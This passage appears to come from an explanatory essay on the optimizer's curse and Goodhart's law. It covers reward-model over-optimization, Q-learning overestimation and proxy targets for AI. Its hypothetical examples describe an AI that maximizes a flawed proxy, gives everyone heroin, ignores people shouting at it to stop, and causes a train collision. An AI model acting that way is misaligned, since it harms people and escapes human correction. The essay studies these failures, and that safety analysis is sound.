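Selecting for extremely high estimates can do much worse than choosing at random when errors are heavy-tailed and depend on true value. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, true values are never below 0 and average 1, and the acts worth least tend to have the largest errors. If the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x², acts with estimates above 20 are worth about 0.0025 on average. Majka and El-Mhamdi use the term "strong" only for cases like this, where optimization drives true value to its minimum.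 By their definitions, the case with independent power-law errors is weak.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the true value of the selected act falls without limit as selection gets harder. The errors average zero and have the same variance for every act, but worse acts have errors with heavier tails. An audit that compared only the mean and variance of the errors would find no difference between good and bad acts.

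El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a more concrete case, an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it shows them. The designers test 100,000 versions of the algorithm on a model of the user that underestimates this drift. The estimates correlate at 0.8 with the true scores, but the version with the highest estimate has a true score of 986, while the best version scores 56,539. The authors don't consider this compelling evidence about real systems, because the model is very simple.

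### The tails of real scoring models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. AI developers train reward models to predict how highly people would rate an answer. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random text were roughly normal, as were Starling's for 16,000 sequences that a chatbot had written. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random text were heavy-tailed. The researchers then used an optimization method to search for text with very high Starling scores, and the best it found scored only about 1.9 points above the chatbot's average.

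Later work mostly agrees about ordinary text. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes widely used open reward models as often roughly light-tailed on prompts like those in their training data, and its experiments had to add heavy tails artificially. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses the term differently. Its scores run from 0 to 1, and a heavy tail means that many answers score close to 1.

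The distribution of scores is only indirect evidence about errors, since each score combines true quality with error. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but they don't show whether the errors depend on quality. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) separated the scores of right and wrong answers to mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers per problem. Right answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more.

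In that situation, wrong answers can come to dominate the top scores even if both groups have normal distributions. Yano and colleagues estimate that the highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score when the number of answers reaches about:

n* = exp[ (μ_R − μ_W)² / 2(σ_W − σ_R)² ]

Here μ_R and μ_W are the average scores of right and wrong answers, and σ_R and σ_W are their standard deviations. Suppose right answers score 2 points higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The crossover comes at about 3,000 answers if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, and at about 7 if it is 2.

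Gui and colleagues directly measured whether top-scoring answers were correct, using 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score was correct at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in code generation. The correctness of the top-scoring answers almost perfectly predicted where limiting the number of answers would help, as did the reward model's general accuracy at ranking answers. The spread of the top scores predicted this no better than chance.

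Such tests apply only to searches about as large as the ones researchers have tried, so a test with 32 answers to each prompt can't show that a search over thousands is safe. Gui and colleagues prove that a defect confined to the top 0.1% of scores can change the expected result of a search over 10 answers by at most 1% of the range of true values. For a search over 1,000 answers, the limit is 63%. In their simulations, one set of power-law errors was so close to normal that the true value of the selected answer was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually return to the average.

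## What more computing power changes: more acts, finer acts, longer plans, better estimates

An agent with more computing power can search a longer list of acts, divide each act into finer variants, plan further ahead, or evaluate each act more carefully. These uses affect the optimizer's curse differently, and more careful evaluation can shrink it. The calculations below assume normally distributed errors. Heavy-tailed errors would make the curse much worse in the longer searches.

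### More acts

With normal errors, the average disappointment is proportional to κ(n), which grows very slowly. The chance that a standard normal draw exceeds a large value x is roughly e^(−x²/2), so about n·e^(−x²/2) of n draws exceed it. That number falls to one at x = √(2 ln n), which is therefore about where the highest draw lies. The approximation is somewhat too high but grows at the right rate:

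| Number of acts | √(2 ln n) | κ(n) | Disappointment if τ = σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1 million | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| 1 billion | 6.4 | 6.1 | 4.3 |

Comparing a million times as many acts less than doubles the disappointment, and the true value of the chosen act grows by the same amount as the disappointment does. Doubling a list of 1,000 acts adds only about 0.14 to each.

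### Finer acts

No foundation has a billion separate health programmes to choose from, so an agent would have to split each programme into versions to fill such a list. For example, a mosquito-net programme might start in one district or another, in March or April, with nets from either of two suppliers. These versions differ much less in true value than separate programmes do.

Suppose the true values of 1,000 versions have a standard deviation of 0.2, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The reliability is about 0.04. The version with the highest estimate looks 3.3 better than the average version but is only 0.13 better. The version that is actually best is 0.65 better than average, so the agent gets about a fifth of the available improvement.

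But near-identical versions usually share much of their error, as several plans for one oil field do, and only the unshared part affects which version wins:

| Share of error variance common to all versions | Standard deviation of the unshared error | Winner's apparent lead over the average version | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 3.31 | 0.13 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.24 |
| 96% | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
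| 99% | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.58 |

At 96%, the unshared error varies as much as the true values, and half of the winner's apparent lead is real. When choosing between finer acts, most of the apparent improvement will therefore be error unless value varies across the variants at least as much as the unshared error does. If value varies less than that, the variant with the highest estimate is still slightly better on average than a random one in this model, but the gain may not justify evaluating so many.

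Splitting can also lead to a much worse choice if the agent splits some options more finely than others. Suppose programme A has one version, which saves 100 lives. Programme B has 1,000 versions, which save 80 lives on average with a standard deviation of 2. Each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 lives. The highest estimate for B averages 113 lives and exceeds the estimate for A about 89% of the time. The foundation therefore usually chooses a version of B that saves about 81 lives, when A would have saved 100.

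Shrinkage would prevent this mistake. The estimates for B average very close to 80 lives and vary hardly more than they would from errors alone. An agent that noticed this would move each estimate toward that average, keeping only about 4% of the difference, and would forecast about 81 lives for the top version.

### Longer plans

Most plans leave some choices for later. An agent overestimates such a plan if it values each later choice at the highest estimate among its options, as Gelman's decision trees in *The optimizer’s curse* show.

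*Evaluation of multilevel decision trees* (Rogard, Gelman and Lu, 2005) illustrates this with two methods of teaching mathematics, each of which works better in some school districts. A planner wants to predict the national average score if every district uses its better method. The planner estimates the results of both methods in each district, takes the higher estimate, and averages these estimates across the country.

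If the two methods are equally good and the errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the higher figure is too high by 0.56σ on average. Adding districts doesn't remove this bias, because every district contributes to it. The national forecast is 0.56σ too high on average with either 20 or 2,000 districts, but its standard error falls from 0.18σ to 0.02σ, so the forecast looks far more accurate than it is. More data within each district would reduce the bias, which depends on how noisy each comparison is. In simulations with 20 districts and three observations of each method per district, Rogard and colleagues found that a bootstrap correction and a Bayesian method both reduced the bias.

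The planner may still pick the right method in each district. But to compare plans, an agent needs the value of each whole plan, and the overestimate is larger for plans that leave more choices open.

When several choices follow one another, their excesses add up. With T later choices, each among m equally good options, the plan looks too good by:

excess = T · κ(m) · σ

The disappointment from a longer plan grows in proportion to the number of later choices, whereas the disappointment from a list of n acts grows only as √(2 ln n). The two results are consistent because a plan with T later choices, each among m options, has mᵀ complete versions. The total error in each version has a standard deviation of σ√T, so the highest total error is about √(2 ln mᵀ) · σ√T, which equals Tσ√(2 ln m).

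Later choices also have real value when the options differ. Suppose a plan contains five later choices among ten options each, with τ and σ both equal to 1:

| | Value added by the five later choices |
|---|---|
| Forecast from the highest estimates | 10.9 |
| True value if the agent later relies on the same estimates | 5.4 |
| True value if the agent learns the exact values before choosing | 7.7 |

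Even perfect information at the time of each choice would not make the forecast correct. A rival plan with no later choices and a known advantage of 9 would look worse than this plan, though it would be better in either case.

### Overestimation in Q-learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, found this problem in a widely used method called Q-learning. The program keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each state, such as a position in a game. After an action brings a reward R and leads to a new state, the program moves its estimate of that action's value towards:

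R + γ · (highest estimated value of any action in the new state)

Here γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The highest estimate tends to be too high, and the update passes the excess back to the earlier state.

Suppose there are m actions and the errors in their estimated values are spread evenly between −ε and ε. In 1993, Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz showed that a single update can then be too high by up to γε(m − 1)/(m + 1), according to van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*. With ten actions and γ = 0.99, that is 0.81ε.

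The excess can grow much larger as it passes through many states. If all the actions are equally good and fresh errors of the same size arise in every state, the average excess B settles where B = γ(B + 0.82ε). With γ = 0.99, B is about 81ε, so errors of at most 1 point can produce forecasts about 81 points too high.

In practice the overestimate is larger for some states than for others, so the program learns to prefer the wrong ones. Van Hasselt and colleagues studied this in DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from screen pixels. Its estimates often ended well above the rewards it earned. In two games where the overestimation was extreme, its scores dropped when the overestimation began.

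Like cross-fitting, their remedy uses one set of estimates to select the action and another to evaluate it. If the two sets have independent errors, the second is no more likely to overestimate an action because the first did. Their version, Double DQN, gave more accurate values and much higher scores on several games, so the bias had been harming the choices as well as the forecasts.

The remedy is incomplete because Double DQN takes its second set of estimates from an older copy of the same neural network, and the two copies share some errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as only partly reducing the bias.

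### Searching through chains of reasoning

A similar problem arises when language models search for a solution step by step. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of beam search in which a program keeps k partial solutions and generates k continuations of each. The program then keeps the k continuations with the highest scores and repeats the process, for up to 24 steps.

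They ran this search with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. One scorer was the model's own confidence in the text, measured by perplexity. The other was a process reward model, which developers train to judge whether a step of reasoning is correct. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when k rose from one to four:

| Model | Scored by the model's confidence | Scored by the process reward model |
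|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +0.1 | +3.4 |
| Llama | −5.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral | −3.9 | +8.9 |

The gains are each about twice their standard error, and the two losses are each less than 1.5 times theirs. So the evidence that search helps with a good scorer is stronger than the evidence that it hurts with a poor one.

Dalal and colleagues explain the results with a model in which one candidate is correct and has a true quality Δ above the others. They predict that search stops helping when the number of candidates exceeds:

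n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

This is about 8 if Δ is twice the standard deviation of the error, and 91 if it is three times. Beyond that number, the highest-scoring wrong candidate tends to outscore the correct one, and they expect accuracy to fall below that of a program that doesn't search.

But their assumptions don't imply such a fall. Under those assumptions, every candidate has an independent error of the same size, and taking the highest score still beats picking at random. If the losses for Llama and Mistral are real, they probably come from errors that depend on the candidate. For example, a model may assign high confidence to steps that read fluently but are wrong.

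Longer chains also give a search more chances to discard its last workable partial solution, after which it cannot recover. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) shows that these risks compound over the steps. A 24-step search succeeds 79% of the time if each step has a 99% chance of keeping a workable solution, but only 29% of the time if that chance is 95%. Generating more candidates at each step may not help, because it also gives the scorer more wrong candidates to overrate.

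### Better estimates

An agent can instead use its computing power to reduce the errors. Averaging m independent evaluations of an act divides the error variance by m. Suppose the agent can afford 1,000 evaluations in total, and that both the true values and the errors of a single evaluation have a standard deviation of 1:

| Acts compared | Evaluations of each act | True value of the chosen act | Disappointment |
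|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 500 | 2 | 2.48 | 1.24 |
| 200 | 5 | 2.51 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.39 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.53 | 0.02 |

Evaluating 100 acts ten times each leads to a slightly better choice than evaluating 1,000 acts once, and reduces the disappointment by about 90%. The choice is best at around 200 acts, but its quality varies little between 100 and 500. Within that range, the agent can make its forecast much more accurate by evaluating fewer acts more times each, with almost no effect on the quality of the choice.

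It can do better still by evaluating every act once and then returning to the most promising ones. One rule from simulation research evaluates each trailing act a number of times proportional to (σ/δ)², where δ is the gap between its estimate and the leader's. An act half as far behind therefore gets four times as many evaluations.

### Errors that repetition doesn't remove

Repeating an estimate reduces random error but not systematic error, such as a wrong figure for a vaccine's effect. Systematic errors make the ranking of acts less accurate when they differ from one act to another.

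Suppose half of the error variance in a single evaluation is systematic and differs independently between acts. With τ still equal to 1, the average disappointment is:

| Number of acts | One evaluation each | Ten evaluations each | Unlimited evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.11 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.43 | 1.32 |
| 1 million | 3.44 | 2.15 | 1.99 |

Some disappointment remains however often the agent repeats its evaluations, because some of the error isn't random. If all of it were random, the last column would be zero. Most of the possible reduction comes within the first ten evaluations, and the remaining disappointment still grows with the number of acts.

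Systematic error also changes how the agent should divide its 1,000 evaluations. With this error, the agent chooses an act with a true value of 2.29 if it evaluates 1,000 acts once each, compared with 2.01 if it evaluates 100 acts ten times each. However, its forecast of the chosen act's value is about twice as far off when it evaluates 1,000 acts.

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured something close to this in language models. They had two models generate 128 answers to each problem in a set covering mathematics, programming and puzzles. Each model then scored its own answers many times, and the researchers averaged the scores. They paired right answers with wrong ones and defined ranking error as the share of pairs in which the wrong answer scored at least as high as the right one.

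Averaging repeated scores improves the ranking of a pair only if the right answer has the higher expected score. Suppose single scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and the wrong answer's expected score is half a point higher. One round of scoring misranks the pair about 55% of the time, and the average of 100 rounds misranks it about 88% of the time. If the right answer's expected score is half a point higher instead, averaging 100 rounds reduces the chance of a mistake from 45% to 12%.

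The researchers split the ranking error into squared bias and variance. If the procedure misranks a pair with probability p, they count p² as squared bias and the remaining p(1 − p) as variance. Between the 10th and 20th rounds of scoring, the variance fell by 19% to 28%, while the squared bias changed by at most 8%. By the 20th round, squared bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. Extrapolating the trend, they estimate that this share would reach 91% to 99% with more computing power.

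That last range is less informative than it seems. With enough averaging, the procedure ranks almost every pair the same way every time, so by this definition all the remaining error is bias, however small it is. The amount of remaining error is better evidence. After accuracy had levelled off, the models' 128 answers included a right one more often than the models picked one, by an average of 14.3 percentage points. Buvanesh and colleagues found a similar gap of about 9 points when a more capable model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose among eight attempts at command-line tasks.

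One of their examples shows how such an error arises. A problem asked for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers, which is 1/576. Of the 128 answers, 45 were correct, but 67 were 576, the result of assuming that all three numbers were greater than 1. When the researchers had the model score one of these wrong answers 20 times, it gave full marks 19 times. Repetition did not remove the error, but changing the method of evaluation did. When the model scored the same answer alongside three others, it usually gave 1 or 2 points out of 10. In one comparison that included a correct answer, the model identified the mistaken assumption.

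### Accurate models that still mislead

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that an agent can't rely on a model's predictions about its acts just because the model was accurate when tested. Suppose the benefit of a drug rises steadily with the dose, from 0 at no dose to 100 at a dose of 0.99, then falls back to 0 at a dose of 1. An analyst has unlimited noiseless data, spread evenly over all doses, and fits a straight line through the origin.

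The line has a slope of 99.5, explains about 96% of the variation in benefit, and has a typical error of about 6 points. But its highest prediction is a benefit of 99.5 at a dose of 1, where the true benefit is 0. Fitting the line again to new data would give the same result, because none of the error is random. Van Hasselt and his colleagues had found a similar effect in Q-learning. When they fitted curves to exact values at some states, the curves were wrong between those states, and the highest of ten curves was usually above the true value.

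A more flexible model doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because flexible models need regularization, which constrains their estimates to keep them from fitting noise. Bastani and colleagues give the example of an agency that places refugees in two cities and has sent almost all of them to city B. A characteristic such as education raises a refugee's chance of finding work by the same amount in both cities. With so few refugees in city A, this is hard to distinguish from a benefit that exists only in B, so a common form of regularization attributes half the effect to each explanation. The model then predicts a gain from sending educated refugees to B and the others to A, when the true gain is zero.

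Cross-fitting and Double Q-learning can't correct this error. They need a second estimate whose errors are independent of the first estimate's, but a second model trained on fresh data would divide the credit in the same way.

Bastani and colleagues then built a larger simulation of refugee resettlement with 43 locations. They made employment depend on the refugee and on the location, but not on the combination, so no assignment that filled every location could raise the expected employment rate. They trained prediction models on 33,000 simulated refugees, assigned 1,000 others to the locations that looked best, and used the same models to predict the results. The type of model an earlier study had used on real refugees predicted a gain of about 60%.

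Much of that 60% is probably random error, because the model, a set of boosted decision trees, changes considerably when retrained. Judging the assignments with models trained on resampled data reduced the false gain. A simpler and more stable model, a form of logistic regression, predicted a smaller false gain, but resampling did not reduce it, which is better evidence of systematic error.

The method is common. Of 55 papers examined from ten years of *Management Science* that reported gains from optimized decisions, 53 based the gain on a model's predictions, and 35 used the same model that had chosen the decisions.

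Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, who did the original refugee study, replied with evidence from real data. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026) estimates the gain without a prediction model. The agency's past assignments had been close to random, so some refugees had by chance gone where the algorithm would have sent them. The team looked at how those refugees fared and gave more weight to those whose placement had been less likely.

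On the original data, the model had predicted that employment would rise by 13.2 percentage points, from a base of 33.7%. The estimate without a model was 14.2 points. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's curse did not inflate their results. They suggest that their models understated the differences between locations, because regularization pulled the predictions towards the average. For a later version, they used a Bayesian model. Its forecasts should be right on average, even for selected acts, if the prior is reasonable.

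This is weak evidence against a false gain as large as the one in the simulation. The 95% confidence interval for the 14.2-point estimate runs from −0.4 to 28.8, so the true gain could be far below the prediction. On the later data, the model predicted 8.4 points and the estimate without a model was 4.3, with an interval from −7.0 to 15.7. Estimates that combined the two methods were about 8.5 points, closer to the model's prediction.

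### Better models

A more capable agent may also have better models of the world, which reduce systematic error directly. Buvanesh and colleagues tested this by having different models score the answers of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. When the more capable GPT-OSS-20B scored the answers instead of Qwen3.5-4B itself, the ranking error fell from 0.17 to 0.07 in mathematics and from 0.23 to 0.13 in programming. The share of problems for which the top-scoring answer was correct rose from 67.6% to 75.0% in mathematics and from 57.0% to 71.6% in programming.

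Averaging the scores of several models can also help, because it reduces the errors they don't share. But models often share errors. A judge from another developer, Gemma-4-E4B, was about as biased as Qwen3.5-4B on the programming problems, and the two disagreed on 13.9% of the pairs. The published figures imply that Gemma also misranked roughly two-thirds of the pairs that Qwen misranked.

In the normal model, a fairly small reduction in systematic error can offset the effect of a much longer search. With unlimited evaluations and half of the original error variance systematic, the disappointment was 1.32 for 1,000 acts. An agent that compares a million acts can keep the disappointment at that level by reducing the standard deviation of its systematic error by about 21%. If its models improve by more than that, its forecasts become more accurate even though it compares a thousand times as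 many acts, and its choices also improve.

This calculation assumes that the error shrinks among the acts the search selects, which better average accuracy doesn't guarantee. In the drug example, suppose the benefit peaks at a dose of 0.999 instead of 0.99. The straight line's typical error falls from about 6 points to 2. But the line is still highest at a dose of 1, where it predicts a benefit of almost 100 and the patient gets none. A single trial at that dose would reveal the mistake, but more trials at lower doses would only make the line look more trustworthy.

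## When the agent's target differs from what is valued

In the drug example, the agent was trying to predict the right target, the patient's benefit, but its model was wrong about one dose. An agent can also have the wrong target, as a foundation does if it ranks its programmes by the number of patients treated. Even with a perfect count, the foundation would not know which programme saves the most lives. The number of patients is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the agent optimizes in place of what people value.

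### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once policymakers relied on them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that Marilyn Strathern later generalized this to any measure that becomes a target, which is the familiar form of Goodhart's law. Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse*, a reference article on AI safety on Arbital, gives the example of IBM, which once paid programmers by the line of code. This gives programmers a reason to write longer programs, so line count becomes a worse measure of their productivity.

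*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. Garrabrant illustrates each with basketball in *New paper* (2018), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

The regressional variant of Goodhart's law occurs when the proxy equals the goal plus noise. In Garrabrant's example, height helps in basketball, but so do other things, so a random seven-footer is probably not as good as the best player, who is 6'3".

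In the extremal variant, very high values of the proxy come from circumstances unlike those in which people observed its relationship to what is valued. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", grew so tall because of a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk. The straight line in the drug example fails the same way.

The causal variant occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but practising basketball won't make anyone taller. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that an agent's actions can also break a relationship it understood correctly. If a company builds many windmills where the wind is strong, the windmills slow the wind.

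In the adversarial variant, other people exploit the measure for their own ends. If teams select for height, aspiring players may lie about theirs.

### Where the optimizer's curse fits

Manheim and Garrabrant write the regressional variant as M = G + noise, where M is the metric and G is the goal. This is the same model as Y = μ + ε, so the optimizer's curse is the regressional variant. They call this variant the most fundamental of the four because it occurs whenever the measure is inexact.

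*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional variant isn't Goodhart's law. The normal model gives this objection some support. In that model, an extra unit of estimated value goes with r extra units of true value however high the estimate is, so the relationship doesn't collapse.

The proof of the optimizer's curse doesn't cover the other variants, because it assumes that repeated estimates of the same act average out to its true value. An example from *The Three Levels of Goodhart’s Curse*, an early version of the taxonomy, contains no noise at all. The proxy can be any whole number from 0 to 1,000. The goal equals the proxy, except that when the proxy is 1,000 the goal is 0. The two have a correlation of 0.994. Suppose an agent samples acts at random and takes the one with the highest proxy value:

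| Acts sampled | Chance of including the bad act | Average goal value of the chosen act |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 900 |
| 100 | 10% | 895 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 367 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0.05 |

Measuring the bad act again doesn't help, because its proxy value is 1,000 every time. Shrinking all the proxy values towards their average doesn't help either, because the bad act still has the highest one.

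An agent can avoid the causal variant if it has a correct model of what each act would cause. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a correlation among observed outcomes differs from a comparison of what would happen under each policy. The adversarial variant is harder to model because the errors depend on how the agent chooses. Once charities learn that a foundation ranks them by patients treated, they have a reason to treat many people who are barely ill. But Sienicki and Sienicki stress that none of the four mechanisms makes every proxy harmful.

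### Goodhart's curse

Yudkowsky combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law and called the result Goodhart's curse. An AI that optimizes a proxy for human values will tend to find the places where the proxy is too high, even if it has no wish to exploit them. His argument uses three quantities:

- V is what people actually value.
- T is the formal target that the designers give the AI, in the hope that it matches V.
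- U is the AI's current estimate of T.

The error that matters to people then has two parts:

U − V = (U − T) + (T − V)

The argument runs as follows:

1. Designers can't state V exactly, so T is higher than V for some acts.
2. As the AI learns more about the world, U approaches T.
3. The AI takes the act with the highest U, which is increasingly the act with the highest T.
4. A wider search is more likely to include acts for which T is far above V.
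5. Those acts score higher on T than acts that really are very good.
6. A capable AI will therefore tend to choose an act that is worth much less than T indicates, and perhaps very little.

Learning doesn't reduce the gap between T and V, because the AI is learning about T. In the normal model, learning even increases that gap for the chosen act. Suppose V has a standard deviation of 1 across acts, the gap between T and V has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the AI's error about T starts with a standard deviation of 1. All three are independent, and learning removes the AI's error about T:

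| | Average U − T | Average T − V | Average V of the chosen act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 acts, before learning | 2.16 | 0.54 | 2.16 |
| 1,000 acts, after learning | 0 | 0.72 | 2.90 |
| 1 million acts, after learning | 0 | 1.09 | 4.35 |

Once the AI knows T, an act can rank highest only because V is high or because T exceeds V, so both V and the gap between T and V tend to be larger for the chosen act. The gap grows as Yudkowsky predicts, but the outcome also gets better. For the outcome to get worse, acts with a large gap would have to displace the good ones, as step 5 claims, and that doesn't happen in this model.

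Step 2 is an idealization. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, point out that training never produces a model that meets its formal objective exactly. The model can represent only some functions, the data are finite, and training stops before it finds the best solution. This adds another gap, between T and what the AI pursues, which if anything strengthens the argument.

Maier and colleagues also argue that under strong optimization, outcomes plausibly get worse by default as the proxy rises, because the gap between the proxy and what is valued is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a milder result. They don't estimate how likely such outcomes are. Not knowing the gap's form is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the gap is the harmful kind.

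### Treating the target as evidence about human values

An obvious remedy is to have the AI treat U as an uncertain estimate of V instead of as a goal in itself. Yudkowsky agrees that designers should want this. But the designers would have to define what counts as evidence about V and how the AI should interpret it. That definition becomes part of T, and any mistake in it creates another gap between T and V.

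*Using expected utility for Good(hart)* argues more hopefully that ordinary expected utility maximization can work well if the agent accounts for all of its uncertainty and knowledge. The post's example has 1,005 things that people might care about, but a smaller one shows the idea. Suppose an agent has a budget of 100. It knows that one thing matters to people, and gives each of ten others a 10% chance of mattering. If the value of each thing that matters is the logarithm of the amount spent on it, the agent maximizes expected utility by spending 50 on the first thing and 5 on each of the others. An agent that optimized only for the thing it was sure about would spend nothing on the rest.

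This protection depends on diminishing returns. If value were proportional to spending, the same agent would put all 100 into the first thing. *All I know is Goodhart* describes another case where uncertainty makes no difference. If every possible error in the proxy is exactly as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel out in the expected value, and the agent maximizes the proxy as if the proxy were certain to be correct.

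The agent's hypotheses about what people value may also all be wrong. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* points out that strong guarantees for Bayesian methods often require at least one of the agent's hypotheses to be true. If people care about something that none of the hypotheses includes, the agent will devote no resources to it. This is the same problem as a mistaken prior, except that the prior is about what people value.

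*Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* generally favours averaging over possible human values, but acknowledges this limit. It cites Stuart Russell's example of an AI whose target includes only world GDP and human survival. However those two quantities are combined, the target gives no weight to happiness.

### Caution about moral uncertainty

A stronger safeguard is to make the AI avoid acts when it is unsure how good they are. Yudkowsky's counterexample is an AI whose designers define human values in terms of what human brains want. Unknown to them, the act that scores highest on this definition is giving everyone heroin. Suppose the AI subtracts twice its uncertainty about T from its estimate, and compares this act with funding clinics:

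| Stage | Act | Estimate U | Uncertainty about T | Cautious score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Fund clinics | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Early | Give everyone heroin | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Advanced | Fund clinics | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Advanced | Give everyone heroin | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Early on, the AI knows little about brains, so it treats what people say and do as evidence about T, and its caution keeps it away from heroin. Later it scans a brain in detail and becomes certain about T. It then chooses heroin, and people shouting at it to stop no longer give it any new information about its target. The safeguard depended on the AI's uncertainty about T, so once that uncertainty was gone, it no longer protected people from the gap between T and V.

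Designers could instead choose a target about which the AI can never become certain. But if no evidence can resolve its uncertainty, people's objections can't either, so the AI might again ignore them. Designers could also make the AI so cautious that it avoids every act for which T might be too high. Yudkowsky expects that such an AI might never act. Its programmers would then be tempted to switch off the caution in cases that looked safe, and the search would find any mistakes in their definition of "safe".

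These examples show that the safeguard can fail, but Arbital's article doesn't estimate how often it would. That depends on whether the AI remains uncertain about the acts for which T is wrong.

### Conditions under which optimizing a proxy backfires

Yudkowsky concedes in the same article that nobody had yet stated convincingly when Goodhart's curse applies. He credits Garrabrant with pointing out the main difficulty. If the proxy and the goal are jointly normal and positively correlated, choosing the act with the highest proxy value is the best policy and will probably produce a very good result. Anyone who predicts a bad result therefore has to explain how the real case differs from this one.

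Heavy-tailed errors are one such difference, as the theorems discussed earlier show. A limit on what is possible is another. *The Three Levels of Goodhart’s Curse* takes the normal case and removes every act that lies outside a circle. Suppose the proxy and the goal each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the squares of their values can't add up to more than 25:

| Proxy value | Average goal value |
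|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 4.9 | 0.9 |
| 5.0 | 0 |

At first, a higher proxy value goes with a higher goal value. Near the edge of the circle, the proxy value can rise further only if the goal value falls. Only about one act in 10,000 has a proxy value above 3.6, and about one in 100 million has one above 4.5. A test of a few thousand acts would therefore not reveal the decline.

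Limited resources can create such an edge. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which all the things people value compete for the same resources and the proxy omits some of them. Once the agent has maximized the proxy, everything the proxy omits is at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the agent could raise the proxy further by moving resources from the omitted things to the measured ones.

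In Neth's example, people value happiness x and beauty y equally, the agent maximizes only happiness, and resources limit the two to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If both start at 3, the total value is 6. The agent can first use spare resources to raise happiness without reducing beauty, which brings the total to about 6.6. After that, it can raise happiness further only by reducing beauty, and it continues until beauty is 0 and happiness, now the whole total, is 4.25. But if both start at 2, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, so people end up slightly better off even though the agent leaves them no beauty.

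Neth therefore proposes a condition for when maximizing the proxy leaves things worse than they are now. The proxy must omit something that is currently above its minimum and whose loss would make things worse overall, whatever else improved. A university department that maximizes its number of publications plausibly meets this condition. If none of its papers had any significance, publishing more of them would not make up for it.

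Neth concludes that consequentialist decision procedures, including cost-benefit analysis, are often self-defeating in the long run if they maximize a fixed measure. The result describes the end point of optimization, but not how much optimization it takes to get there. A foundation that controls a small part of a health budget may never come close to that point. Neth thinks the problem is more serious for AI systems, because developers optimize them heavily and deploy them widely.

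### How small an error can be catastrophic

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, suppose that designers can test how closely an AI's values match human values before deploying it. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimizing it ever harder drives human value to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting point and method of optimization.

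In one of their examples, an AI controls two railway switches. People rate the four possible settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last makes two trains collide. An AI that agrees about the first three but rates the collision 1.0 will cause it. They prove that in any finite world where people rate no state as perfect, a proxy can be catastrophic even if it gets only one rating wrong.

If the states form a continuous range, then for any test that allows even a small error in a small share of cases, some catastrophic proxy will pass. Such a proxy can match human values almost everywhere but have a narrow spike at the worst state. An AI can also go wrong if its objective includes everything people value but trades those things off differently than people would. A restaurant AI whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might sacrifice satisfaction completely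 to serve more meals.

Cross and colleagues acknowledge that these theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. If one of the four railway ratings, picked at random, were replaced by a random number between 0 and 1, the collision would have the highest rating only 2.5% of the time.

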